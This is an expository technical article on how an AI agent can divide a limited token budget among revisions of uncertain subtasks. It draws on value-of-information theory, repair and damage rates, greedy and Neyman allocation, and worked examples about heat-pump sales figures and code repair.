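# How an AI agent should allocate a limited revision budget across many uncertain subtasks

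## The problem an agent faces when it cannot recheck everything

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, searching, running code and reading the results. Long tasks break into parts, and an agent usually has an answer for every part well before all of those answers are good. More work would improve some of them, but it takes time and money, so the agent has to choose which answers to revise.

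Suppose a company asks a research agent how many heat pumps households bought last year in each of twenty countries. The agent can use up to 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers bill for. Its first pass uses 150,000 and produces a figure for every country. Many of the figures come from national statistics offices. Five come from a trade association that may count air conditioners as heat pumps, one is a guess based on a neighbouring country's sales, and two come from an undated news article. Rechecking a figure takes about 10,000 tokens, so the agent can recheck only five with the remaining 50,000.

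Each country here is a subtask, a piece of the agent's work with its own provisional answer. In other jobs a subtask might be an exam question, a function in a program or one stage of a data pipeline. A revision is any further work on a subtask that may change its answer. All the subtasks draw on one shared budget of 50,000 tokens, so reopening Norway may mean leaving Poland alone. The improvement Poland's answer would have had is then the opportunity cost of reopening Norway. If each country had its own 10,000 tokens, the agent could spend them without giving up work on another country.

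There are 15,504 ways to pick five countries from twenty, and the choice is hard because the agent doesn't know what each revision would achieve. The least reliable figure may be impossible to improve because the country publishes no data, while one that looks sound may be off by half and take a single search to fix. It helps to distinguish need, which is how likely the present answer is to be inadequate, from gain, which is how much a particular revision would improve it.

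Agents increasingly work under these conditions, according to *R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tests how language models handle several problems under one budget. It cites figures showing that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage at least three agents at once in a given week, all drawing on finite quotas. Most research has studied an easier problem. Of the nine evaluations the paper compares, including its own, only three make tasks compete for a shared budget. The others give each task its own allowance or ration the budget within a single task. A model can do well on those without ever having to take tokens from one task to give to another, so a good score is weak evidence that it would divide 50,000 tokens sensibly among twenty countries.

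### Three kinds of revision

The agent can use more compute on a finding, recheck it, or call a tool. These options draw on different resources and can fix different errors.

More compute means more test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses while answering. The model reasons for longer, or it answers the same question several times and the agent keeps the most common answer. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, one response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills as output although the user never sees them. Repeated samples can run in parallel, which uses more tokens but adds little waiting time. More compute can correct an arithmetic mistake or a premature conclusion, but it can't supply Portugal's sales figure if neither the model nor its notes contain it.

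A recheck gives the model its existing answer and asks it to find errors. Much of the budget for a recheck goes to rereading the answer, the reasoning behind it and often the sources before the model writes a verdict. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right, and the damage rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Damage is the greater risk when most of the answers being rechecked are already correct. Unlike a fresh sample, which starts again from the question, a recheck also inherits the approach the model used to reach its answer. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025), a theoretical paper on how models might supervise their own reasoning, cites a finding that models lose nearly 20% of their performance when they commit early to a poor approach, and that later refinement recovers little of it.

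A tool call, such as a web search, a database query or a test run, brings in information from outside the model, so it can settle questions that more thinking could not. It also takes time, uses tokens when the model reads the result, and may incur a fee or count against a quota. In the worked example in *Task budgets*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, the model audits a code repository and uses 19,000 tokens, of which 4,000 are tool output. A call may also fail to help, since a search can return nothing or a plausible page with the wrong figure.

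Real revisions often mix the three, as when a recheck prompts a search. The distinction still affects the plan, because the operator's counting rules determine how much of the budget each kind uses. For Codex, rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*, describes separate weights for the tokens a model writes and the tokens it reads. The sample configuration weights writing at 1.0 and reading at 0.1, so reading a 10,000-token document uses as much of the budget as 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Both weights default to 1.0, which makes the same document use ten times as much. Searches and rechecks involve a lot of reading, so under the default they look much worse relative to long reasoning, even though their usefulness hasn't changed.

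### How the subtasks combine

What a corrected answer is worth depends on what happens to it afterwards, and three settings call for different methods.

If the company will use each of the twenty figures separately, each correct figure has its own value, and the agent's score is the sum of those values. In R^3-Bench, for example, a model receives six problems under one budget and earns a point for each correct final answer. Correcting one answer doesn't change the value of correcting another, so the agent can value each revision separately, and the subtasks are linked only by the shared budget.

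The company may instead want a single total for all twenty countries. Each finding then matters according to how much error it adds to that total. A figure that is off by half in a country with 1% of sales shifts the total by half a percent, while a 5% error in a country with 40% of sales shifts it by 2%. Errors can also cancel. Suppose they are independent, and one country's figure has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of its error) of 10,000 units while the other nineteen have 1,000 each. Variances, which are the squares of standard deviations, add up, so the total has a standard deviation of about 10,900. Finding the exact value of the one bad figure reduces that to about 4,400. Doing the same for any one of the others reduces it by only about 46 units, which is hardly worth a search. Errors with a common cause can add up instead of canceling. When the five figures from the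 trade association all include air conditioners, their errors are in the same direction, and one query about the association's definition may improve the total more than rechecking any single country.

In many agent jobs, each step relies on the output of the one before. For example, an agent might find a dataset, clean it, fit a model, test the result, and write it up. If all five steps must be right and each is independently right 90% of the time, the whole job comes out right 59% of the time. Improving one step to 99% raises this to 65%. But if one of the other steps is right only 20% of the time, the job starts at 13%, and the same improvement adds little more than one percentage point. The value of improving a step therefore depends on how reliable the other steps are. It also takes more work to revise an early step the longer the agent waits, because a change to the first step can force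 it to redo everything that follows.

### Fixed plans, changing plans and self-monitoring

The agent could choose all five findings before it reopens any of them. A fixed plan takes few tokens to make, a person can inspect it beforehand, and all five revisions can run at once. However, it can't adapt to what the agent learns during the work. The first revision might confirm that the trade association counts air conditioners, which would make the other four countries that rely on it better candidates for revision. It might also finish in 3,000 tokens and leave 7,000 to spare. An agent that updates its plan after each revision can use both facts, but it spends some tokens on deliberation and has to wait for each result.

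Wang and colleagues count a change of plan as resource-rational only if the model makes it in response to a new observation and it makes sense given progress, cost, expected value or the remaining budget. They don't count initial planning or bookkeeping alone.

The agent has to judge its own answers and then act on that judgment. The psychologists Nelson and Narens separated these two activities in a 1990 theory of human memory, which Oh and Gobet restate in terms of language models. The theory has an object level, which does the work, such as searching memory for a name, and a meta level, which supervises it. Monitoring gives the meta level information about the work, such as how close the search is to succeeding. Control sends decisions back to the object level, such as whether to keep searching or give up. Monitoring and control are logically independent.

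For an agent, that independence means either one can fail while the other works. It may correctly rate Poland's figure as its weakest and then use its tokens revising Norway's. Or it may follow a sound spending rule using confidence ratings that are unrelated to accuracy. Both agents waste the budget, but the first needs a better rule and the second needs a better signal, meaning something it can observe before revising that predicts the gain. A builder can also give the two jobs to different components, with the model reporting its confidence and ordinary code deciding what to revise. Oh and Gobet ran no experiments, so their framework is best used as a vocabulary for locating faults. They connect it to the value of computation, a standard for good control defined as the expected improvement from a piece of thinking minus the value of the resources it uses.

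### Budget controls in current model interfaces

As of late 2026, the large providers let builders influence how hard a model works and cap its output. Some products also let them show the model a running count of its remaining budget. The builder or the model still has to divide that budget among subtasks.

Effort settings are the most common control. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels for current Claude models, from low to max, and describes effort as a behavioural signal, not a strict token budget. OpenAI's models have up to seven levels. Google's Gemini 3 models have thinking levels from minimal to high, depending on the model, and *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes these as relative guidelines that don't guarantee a token count.

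The effort setting is a blunt way to allocate a revision budget because it changes several kinds of revision at once. Lower effort makes Claude think less and make fewer tool calls. In Claude Code, it also reduces how many files the agent reads and how much it verifies, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, so a builder who lowers effort to save on reasoning also gets less checking. Higher effort is not always worth the money. Anthropic advises that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of its capability gain by the "high" level, and that "max" often adds only a little over the level below it. Builders can change the effort level mid-conversation on several Claude models and, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, on GPT-6, so an agent can work hard on one subtask and lightly on the next.

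A hard cap on output tokens includes the hidden reasoning. When a model reaches the cap, the response ends, sometimes before any visible answer, and the user still pays for the reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking* says the cap does not change how the model allocates its thinking, and recommends a lower thinking level to anyone who wants to save money without truncated answers. OpenAI also has a cap on total calls across all its built-in tools within one response, and its *Create a model response* says the system ignores any further attempts.

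A model that can see its remaining budget can plan around it. Anthropic's task budgets, still in beta, show Claude a running token countdown that covers thinking, tool calls, tool results and output across a whole stretch of agent work. The budget is advisory, and Anthropic warns that Claude may exceed it when stopping would be more disruptive than finishing. Codex comes closer to a shared budget. It sets one token limit for all the agent threads in a session and, by default, sends a reminder after each tenth is used. Work stops at the limit, although *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that a thread in the middle of a response finishes it first.

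The heat-pump agent's builder may want to enforce a limit of 10,000 tokens on each of its five country subtasks. Task budgets cannot do this because they are advisory and the minimum total is 20,000 tokens. The builder would have to run each country as a separate job, cap every request and keep count of the tokens across requests.

Codex also has a goal mode. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent loops until it judges the goal complete or exhausts its token budget. Neither condition compares the benefit of another loop with the tokens it would use. To use its last 50,000 tokens well, the research agent needs that comparison for every finding it might reopen. It has to answer four questions: what a revision is worth, which findings would gain from one, how to split the budget among them, and when to stop, even if tokens remain.

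## Working out what one revision is worth

Decision theory offers a way to estimate what a piece of information is worth before acquiring it. This value of information is the expected improvement in the final result from learning something before deciding. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) credits Ronald Howard with the first mathematical treatment, in 1966.

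Suppose the company that ordered the heat-pump figures will open a branch in either Norway or Poland. Norway would earn €10 million. Poland would earn €14 million if the agent's sales figure is sound and €4 million if it includes air conditioners, and the agent considers both equally likely. Poland's expected profit is therefore €9 million, so without more information the company should choose Norway. If the agent could first learn whether the figure is sound, the company would choose Poland half the time and earn €14 million, and choose Norway the other half and earn €10 million. Its expected profit would rise from €10 million to €12 million, so checking the figure is worth €2 million.

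Howard's quantity has the same structure for any choice:

VOI(x) = E[ maxₐ E[U(a) | x] ] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here a is an action, U(a) is its utility (profit, in the example), and x is what the agent would observe. E is an expectation, or probability-weighted average, and maxₐ picks the action with the highest expected utility. The last term is the value of the best choice today. The term before it is the value of the best choice after seeing x, averaged over the possible values of x.

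If Poland could earn at most €9 million, nothing the company learned about it would make the company switch from Norway. The value of that information would be zero, however uncertain the figure was. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) states that, in general, information has no instrumental value unless it affects a choice. An agent that always rechecks its most uncertain figure ignores whether the result could affect its choice.

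The value of perfect information, here €2 million, is an upper bound on the value of gathering any information about the same uncertainty, as *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains. Someone who knows the truth can pick the best action in every case, and weaker evidence can't improve on that. The bound is often easy to estimate, so it makes a good first test. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) show in *Selecting Computations* that an optimal agent's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If each search costs €100,000, an optimal agent would run no more than 20 searches on average for the Polish question.

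Hay and colleagues also show that the best thing to check can depend on the value of an option that isn't being checked. In their example, one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with both values equally likely in each case. If there is also a fallback worth 0, checking only the first option is worth 0.25, ignoring the resources a check uses. Checking only the second is worth nothing because it remains the best choice either way. If the fallback is worth 1, checking the second is worth 0.375, which is more than checking the first. An agent can therefore give each finding a fixed priority score when the company uses every figure separately, but not when all the findings inform one decision.

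### Value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to an agent's own thinking, in work published in 1991. Thinking can be informative even when it brings in no new facts. The product of two large numbers follows from the numbers themselves, but the agent doesn't know it until it does the multiplication. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of computation as:

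VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ E[U(a) | b′] − maxₐ E[U(a) | b] ] − cost(c)

The computation c might be one more sample or another thousand tokens of reasoning. The agent's present belief is b, and b′ is the belief it would hold after running c. The outer expectation averages over the beliefs c might produce. By this standard, the agent should keep running the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then act.

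Token use has to be measured in the same units as utility, so a builder needs an exchange rate between tokens and results. When subtasks share a budget, that rate has to reflect what the tokens could achieve in their best alternative use.

### A working rule for right-or-wrong answers

Few findings come with a profit attached, but many are simply right or wrong. For those, the agent needs only three probabilities: e, the chance that the present answer is wrong; r, the repair rate; and d, the damage rate. With probability e the answer is wrong, and the revision then repairs it with probability r. This adds e·r to the chance of ending up right. With probability 1 − e the answer is already right, and the revision then spoils it with probability d, which takes away (1 − e)·d. Hence:

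net value = w · [ e·r − (1 − e)·d ] − k

The weight w is how much the final result improves when this answer goes from wrong to right, and k is how much of the budget the revision uses, expressed in the same units.

This example uses r = 0.4 and d = 0.05 and leaves out the cost. Among 100 answers with e = 0.3, revision repairs 12 of the 30 wrong answers and spoils 3.5 of the 70 right ones, a net gain of 8.5 answers, or 0.085 per answer. Among 100 answers with e = 0.05, the same revision repairs 2 of the 5 wrong answers and spoils 4.75 of the 95 right ones, a net loss of 2.75 answers, or 0.0275 per answer.

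Setting the bracket to zero gives the break-even error probability, e = d/(r + d), which is about 0.11 here. Below that, a revision does harm even when its cost k is zero. A positive cost raises the threshold to (d + k/w)/(r + d). If a revision costs 2% of the value of a right answer, the answer must have at least a 16% chance of being wrong for the revision to break even.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same balance as a ratio by counting answers before and after a revision. At 75% accuracy, the repair rate must exceed three times the damage rate. At 95% accuracy it must exceed 19 times the damage rate, so no revision that damages more than one right answer in 19 can raise accuracy. The more accurate the model, the lower the damage rate must be relative to the repair rate. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about models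 with high initial accuracy, where a small damage rate can cancel a much larger repair rate. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, arrive at Reitich's condition for repeated self-correction.

Perfect information sets an upper limit on the gain here too. A flawless revision has r = 1 and d = 0, so it gains w·e. If an answer has a 5% chance of error, no revision can gain more than 0.05w, so the agent can reject any revision that would use budget worth more than that without estimating r or d.

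The weight w accounts for how subtasks combine. For one step of the earlier five-step pipeline, it is the probability that the other four are right. If each of those four has a 90% chance of being right, w is 0.66 and the gain of 0.085 is worth 0.056 to the whole job. If one of them has only a 20% chance, w drops to 0.15 and the same revision is worth 0.012. A builder may prefer to calculate w in ordinary code, because reasoning models respond weakly to point values when they allocate a shared token budget, according to earlier work cited in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026).

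Repeating the revision gives smaller and smaller gains if r and d stay constant. Starting from e = 0.3, the gains over three rounds are 0.085, 0.047 and 0.026. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that under this assumption accuracy on a question converges to r/(r + d), or 89% in the example. The remaining error, d/(r + d), is the break-even point, where repairs and damage cancel out. If e starts below that point, each revision raises it towards break-even, so a second or third revision can't undo the harm done by the first. In practice the rates probably aren't constant, because the answers that are still wrong after one revision tend to be the ones that are hard to fix.

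An agent has to estimate r and d from past revisions whose outcomes it knows, and the estimates are less reliable for a different kind of revision or a different mix of tasks. Reitich tested this on generated arithmetic problems with five levels of nesting. When the new problems had the same mix of levels as the old, a single pair of rates predicted accuracy after revision to within 0.8 percentage points on average. When all the new problems came from one level, the single pair's average error was 7.1 points, compared with 3.8 when each level had its own rates. This suggests that the heat-pump agent should use separate rates for official statistics and news articles, provided it has enough past cases of each to estimate them.

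### One-step lookahead and its failure

The value of a computation depends on all the computations that might follow it, because it may be useful mainly for what it lets the agent do next. Calculating that value is usually intractable, so the common shortcut is one-step lookahead, which values each computation as if it were the last. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald used this shortcut in an Othello program that soundly beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions. They also showed that the assumption that each computation is the last is untenable in general.

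One-step lookahead can undervalue further sampling when an agent uses majority voting. Suppose the agent samples answers to a yes-or-no question and keeps the more common one, and the vote is 2–0 after two samples. One more sample can only make it 3–0 or 2–1, neither of which changes the majority. One-step lookahead therefore gives that sample a value of zero and the agent stops, even though three more samples could reverse the majority by making the vote 2–3.

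Suppose each sample is right 70% of the time, independently, and yes and no were equally likely at the start. At 2–0, the leading answer has an 84.5% chance of being right. All three further samples give the other answer 7.6% of the time, and switching then raises the chance of being right from 30% to 70%. The batch therefore raises the expected chance of being right by 0.076 × 0.4, or about three percentage points. The agent can get the same gain with about 1.5 samples on average if it draws them one at a time and stops as soon as the remaining ones can't change the majority.

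One-step lookahead can stop too early, but it never continues too long. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it favours another computation, the optimal policy would also continue. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) show that the rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. The repeated revisions above meet that condition, but votes at 2–0 don't.

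The remedy is to value computations in batches. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of computations about one option while treating the best alternative as fixed. Its estimate of a computation's value always lies between the one-step estimate and the true value. The policy is also practical because it splits a problem with many options into separate small ones. In simulations with 25 options of unknown quality, it clearly outperformed the other policies tested. One-step lookahead stopped improving as the penalty per sample fell, because it soon reached a position where no single sample could change the choice. However, the blinkered policy requires each computation to inform only one option. A query about the trade association's definition affects five countries, so the agent would have to value it separately.

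Callaway and colleagues instead learn how far ahead to look. The benefit of one computation is a lower bound on the value of continuing, and the value of perfect information is an upper bound, so their method learns a weighted mixture of the two. On a task where the agent could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before making a yes-or-no prediction, it scored 20.3% better than one-step lookahead on average, and at most 5.2% below the optimum. When the penalty for each computation was very small, the best mixture put most of the weight on perfect information. When the penalty was 100 times larger, it put all the weight on the single step. An agent with the budget for just one recheck of a finding loses little by looking one step ahead, but an agent whose samples each use little of the budget needs to estimate the value of several samples together.

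### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The same thing happens with the quality of evidence as with the number of votes. In the choice between Norway and Poland, the agent might be able to run a check that gives the correct verdict on Poland's figure some fraction of the time. If a check that is right 60% of the time favours Poland, Poland's expected profit rises to exactly €10 million, which only matches Norway's. That check is therefore worth no more than a coin flip. A check that is right 70% of the time is worth €0.5 million, and one that is right 80% of the time is worth €1 million.

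Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described this pattern in 1984. In their model, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains that useful information must then show increasing returns over some range, because free information is never harmful in the theory. Peter Frazier and Warren Powell studied the consequences for budgets in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, where the task is to find the best of several alternatives. When many alternatives look identical, it is often better to ignore some than to measure them all equally. Votes can produce a similar effect across separate subtasks. If three questions each stand at 2–0 and three samples are left, taking one sample for each question gains nothing, while taking all three for one question gains three percentage points on that question.

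The result depends on how a small amount of information is defined. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount by how far the evidence is expected to move the decision-maker's beliefs, and assumes that the evidence is the most useful kind for the decision. The value then has no increasing returns, and even the first small amount is worth something. For example, a search with a 10% chance of finding Poland's official register, and otherwise nothing, is worth a tenth of €2 million, or €200,000, while a check that is always 60% reliable is worth zero. On a tight budget, this favours a lookup that occasionally settles the question over an opinion that always provides weak evidence.

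### Why free information can hurt a model

Free information never hurts an ideal reasoner on average. The reasoner could ignore what it learns and take the action it had already planned, which would leave it as well off as before. Choosing the best action after each possible finding does at least as well.

The repair-and-damage rule can still give a negative value even when revising uses none of the budget, because it assumes that the agent always accepts the revised answer. At e = 0.05, the revision in the example repairs two answers in 100 and spoils 4.75. An agent that knew this would expect a changed answer to be worse, and would keep the original unless it had some other reason to trust the new one. The revision would then be worth zero instead of -0.0275.

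Keeping the old answer only helps if the agent can tell whether it is better than the new one, and a misleading second look can distort that judgment too. When Reitich also gave a model another model's draft to use in revising 357 working programs, the number it broke rose from 28 to 100. An ideal reasoner would have ignored the draft wherever it was unhelpful. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) concludes that the classical assumption that extra computation never has negative value fails for language-model agents, and there is evidence that it harms them in some states.

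This also limits the methods above. Callaway and colleagues rely on decision quality rising steadily with more computation. If a model can change a right answer to a wrong one, the value of a revision can be negative, though the value of perfect information is still an upper bound. A builder can partly restore the lower bound of zero with a separate acceptance test, for example by replacing a program only if the new version passes the tests that the old one failed.

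### Training a model on the value of computation

De Sabbata and colleagues made an early attempt to build this quantity into a language model. Their method, RaM (short for Rational Metareasoning), rewards a piece of written reasoning by how much it helps, minus a charge for its length:

reward = log P(right answer | question, reasoning) − log P(right answer | question) − γ · length

P is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, length is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and γ is the penalty per token. If the reasoning makes the right answer less likely, the reward is negative even before the length penalty is subtracted, so this version of the value of computation can be used to measure harm. Calculating it requires the right answer, which is available only in training, so the model has to learn there which questions deserve long reasoning.

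The training data grew to 4,096 questions on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. In each of five rounds, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning per question, and the researchers trained it on those that scored above the average for their question. They compared RaM with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on reasoning of any length that reaches the right answer. They tested two small Llama models from Meta, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

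Averaged across the datasets, RaM generated 23% fewer tokens than STaR on the smaller model and 32% fewer on the larger. It generated 35% and 42% fewer than the untrained models, which were given worked examples in the prompt. RaM's accuracy was 50.1% on the smaller model and 63.5% on the larger, compared with 47.4% and 61.9% for STaR, with overlapping margins of error.

A model can shorten its reasoning without allocating it better, so the researchers also separated easy questions, which the model could answer without reasoning, from hard ones. On the smaller model, RaM's reasoning was 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% for STaR. On the larger model, the figures were 36.0% and 35.9%, so RaM had learned to write less overall but was no better than STaR at telling where reasoning was needed. On a broader test of unfamiliar questions, the larger model scored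 36.4% with RaM and 40.2% with STaR, although the margins overlap again.

The evidence is therefore mixed on the skill that matters most for a shared budget, and the experiment didn't test a shared budget. The model handled each question separately, with a fixed penalty per token and no tools. De Sabbata and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's reward would also need to penalise tool calls. Oh and Gobet regard the work as evidence that the principle can be put into practice, but note that it optimises reasoning the model could already do and doesn't give the model new ways to monitor itself.

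Several later systems move the decision out of the reasoning model. *MetaCtrl* (2026) uses a separate controller that reassesses, as the work proceeds, whether more reasoning is worthwhile. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) makes choosing the next piece of work an explicit part of the agent. *Thinking Before Thinking* improved results in every matched comparison at its main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. It also used more of its budget than the agents it was compared with, so some of the improvement may come from doing more work rather than choosing it better.

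*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) addresses the narrower question of when to stop revising. In its measurements on three models, each round improved the output less than the one before, while the cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Under those conditions, the best stopping rule uses the same threshold at every round, and it consistently beat the usual practice of stopping after a fixed number of rounds.

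*DeepJEPA* (2026) applies the same idea beyond language models, to a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen after an action. The model can refine each prediction up to four times. During training, the drop in error after each refinement is the label for whether to continue. When gains diminish, requiring the same minimum gain per refinement for every prediction makes the easy ones stop early and leaves the computation for the hard ones.

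## Dividing a fixed budget when the gains are known

An agent with a fixed budget should also require the same minimum gain from every refinement, as DeepJEPA does. The size of the budget determines how high the minimum has to be. Suppose for now that the agent knows each subtask's response curve, the subtask's expected score as a function of the budget it receives. Even then, the best division depends on how the subtasks combine into a result.

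### Equal marginal gains and the shadow price

Suppose a coding agent has three broken functions to repair and a test suite that always detects a correct repair. Each attempt has a 70% chance of fixing the parser, a 30% chance of fixing the date converter and a 5% chance of fixing the scheduler, regardless of earlier attempts. The agent can make six attempts in total.

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then n attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The next attempt adds p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is its marginal gain:

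| Attempt | Parser | Date converter | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.147 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.103 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.072 | 0.041 |

A greedy rule gives each attempt to the function with the largest marginal gain. The parser gets two attempts, the date converter four and the scheduler none, for 1.67 expected repairs. Giving each function two attempts would yield 1.52. Using all six on the scheduler, the function most likely to stay broken, would yield 0.26.

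Greedy allocation is optimal here because the gains fall as you go down each column. The six largest gains are always at the tops of their columns, so the agent can take them in order. Nguyen (2026) uses the same objective to divide samples among questions in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, and credits the proof that greedy allocation is optimal to Fox (1966) and to Federgruen and Groenevelt (1986). Nguyen also shows that after m attempts at each subtask, the next attempt gains most on a subtask with p = 1/(m + 1). After two attempts at each, that is a subtask with a one-in-three chance of success per attempt, so moderately hard subtasks tend to get the most attempts. The scheduler's first attempt is the tenth overall, and it gets the next six as well.

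These figures depend on the perfect checker. If the agent instead chose by majority vote on a yes-or-no question where each sample had a 30% chance of being right, taking three samples rather than one would lower its chance of a right answer from 30% to 22%.

The same rule works for budgets that the agent can divide finely, such as tokens or money. Let xᵢ be the amount spent on subtask i, fᵢ its response curve and B the total budget. The agent wants to maximise Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) subject to Σ xᵢ = B. The standard method introduces a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which charges for each unit of budget:

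L = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) − λ(Σ xᵢ − B)

Setting the derivative with respect to each xᵢ to zero gives

fᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ

In the best division, every subtask that receives any budget has the same marginal gain, λ, and a subtask whose first token would gain less than λ gets nothing. If two subtasks receiving budget had different marginal gains, moving a token from the one with the lower gain to the one with the higher gain would improve the total. When returns diminish throughout for every subtask, this condition is enough to identify the best division.

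The multiplier λ, called the shadow price, is the improvement from one more unit of total budget. In the repair example, a seventh attempt would add 0.072 expected repairs, and removing the sixth would lose 0.103. Any λ between those two figures produces the 2–4–0 split.

A price breaks one large allocation problem into many small ones. *Allocation of Fungible Resources via a Fast, Scalable Price Discovery Method* (2021) applies this to computing jobs that share resources. Once the price is right, each job's best allocation depends only on its own curve and the price. An agent can find the right price by guessing one, working out how much each subtask should get at that price, and adding up the amounts. It then raises the price if the total is over budget or lowers it if the total is under, and repeats. When there are several limits, such as one on tokens and one on searches, each has its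 own price.

The shadow price also sets the cost k in the repair-and-damage rule. Suppose the last 1,000 tokens of the budget raise the expected number of correct answers by 0.005. A recheck that uses 10,000 tokens then has k = 0.05. If its gain before subtracting k is 0.085, its net gain is 0.035. If the budget were tighter and the shadow price twice as high, k would be 0.10 and the agent should skip the same recheck.

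More budget doesn't always help a subtask. *AgentTTS* (2025), a system that divides test-time compute among the stages of a complex task, is based on the observation that performance improves up to some point and may then oscillate or get worse. If performance declines after a peak, the agent can cap the subtask's budget there, provided it knows where the peak is.

### Estimates that add up to a total

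When the company wants one sales total instead of separate figures, the agent should minimise the error in the total. Suppose each check of a country produces an independent, unbiased estimate of its sales, and the agent averages the estimates. If one check has standard deviation σᵢ, the average of nᵢ checks has variance σᵢ²/nᵢ. Let wᵢ be how far the total moves when estimate i moves by one unit, and cᵢ the cost of a check. The agent then wants to

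minimise Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²/nᵢ subject to Σ cᵢnᵢ = B

The Lagrange method gives wᵢ²σᵢ²/nᵢ² = λcᵢ, and therefore

nᵢ ∝ wᵢσᵢ/√cᵢ

This is Neyman allocation. *Another Solution for Some Optimum Allocation Problem* (2022) traces the version where every sample takes the same amount of work to Tschuprow in 1923 and Neyman in 1934, who studied surveys that sample each group of a population separately. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026) derives the version for database queries where some parts of the data take much more work to sample than others.

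Suppose one check has a standard deviation of 40 for Germany and 10 each for Austria and Denmark, in thousands of units. Each check uses the same amount of the budget, which covers twelve. Neyman allocation gives Germany eight checks and the other two countries two each. The variance of the total is then 1,600/8 + 100/2 + 100/2 = 300, compared with 400 + 25 + 25 = 450 if each country gets four checks. Neyman allocation therefore reduces the typical error from about 21,000 units to 17,000.

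Germany has sixteen times Austria's variance but gets only four times as many checks, because each further check of the same country removes less variance than the one before. If a single lookup could settle a figure completely, removing all its variance, the agent should instead rank countries by wᵢ²σᵢ²/cᵢ.

When each check of an item uses more of the budget, the item gets fewer checks but can take a larger share of the budget. If a German check uses four units and the others use one, a budget of 20 covers four German checks and two for each of the others. Germany's share of the checks falls from two thirds to half, but its checks use 80% of the budget.

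The formula rarely gives whole numbers, and *Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (2020) notes that rounding them doesn't always give the best allocation. It points to an exact method that Wright published in 2017, equivalent to the one that assigns US House seats to the states. This method is again greedy. Going from n to n + 1 checks in a country removes w²σ²/[n(n + 1)] of variance, so when all checks use the same amount of budget, the agent gives every country one check and then assigns each remaining check to the country where it removes the most variance.

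All of this assumes that the errors are independent. If every German check relies on the trade association's data, averaging eight of them does not reduce the error they share, and σ/√n makes the result look far more precise than it is.

### Steps that depend on each other

In the five-step pipeline, improving a step was worth more when the other steps were reliable. If steps fail independently, the whole job succeeds with probability P = p₁p₂…pₙ, and a step's weight is the derivative:

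∂P/∂pᵢ = the product of all the other steps' success chances

Suppose an agent finds the right dataset 90% of the time, cleans it correctly 90% of the time and fits the right model 60% of the time. The whole job then succeeds 48.6% of the time. Making the model-fitting step one percentage point more reliable raises the overall success rate by 0.81 points, while the same improvement to either of the other steps raises it by 0.54. An equal improvement always helps most at the weakest step, because the gain is multiplied by the success rates of the other steps, and that product is largest when the lowest rate is left out.

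The difference is usually larger in practice, because a weak step has more errors to fix. A recheck that repairs half of a step's failures raises the success rate of model fitting from 60% to 80% and that of the whole job by 16.2 points. The same recheck on data cleaning raises that step from 90% to 95% and the whole job by 2.7 points. But the weakest step may also be the hardest to improve. If a percentage point of reliability takes more than 1.5 times as many tokens in model fitting as in data cleaning, the agent should spend its tokens on data cleaning.

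To divide a budget over a chain, the agent can maximise log P = Σ log pᵢ(xᵢ) instead of the product P, since the same division maximises both. The best division satisfies pᵢ′(xᵢ)/pᵢ(xᵢ) = λ, so the proportional improvement per token is equal across the chain. The agent can find λ with the same search as before.

An early step that many later steps depend on should get extra weight. Suppose three findings all rely on one definition of a heat pump, and that definition has a 90% chance of being right. The findings are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time when the definition is right, and never when it is wrong. The expected number of correct findings is 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) = 2.16. Making the definition one percentage point more reliable adds 0.024 correct findings, while the same improvement in the work on a single finding adds 0.009. In general, a step's weight is a sum over all the results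 that depend on it. Each result contributes its value multiplied by the chance that everything else it needs is right.

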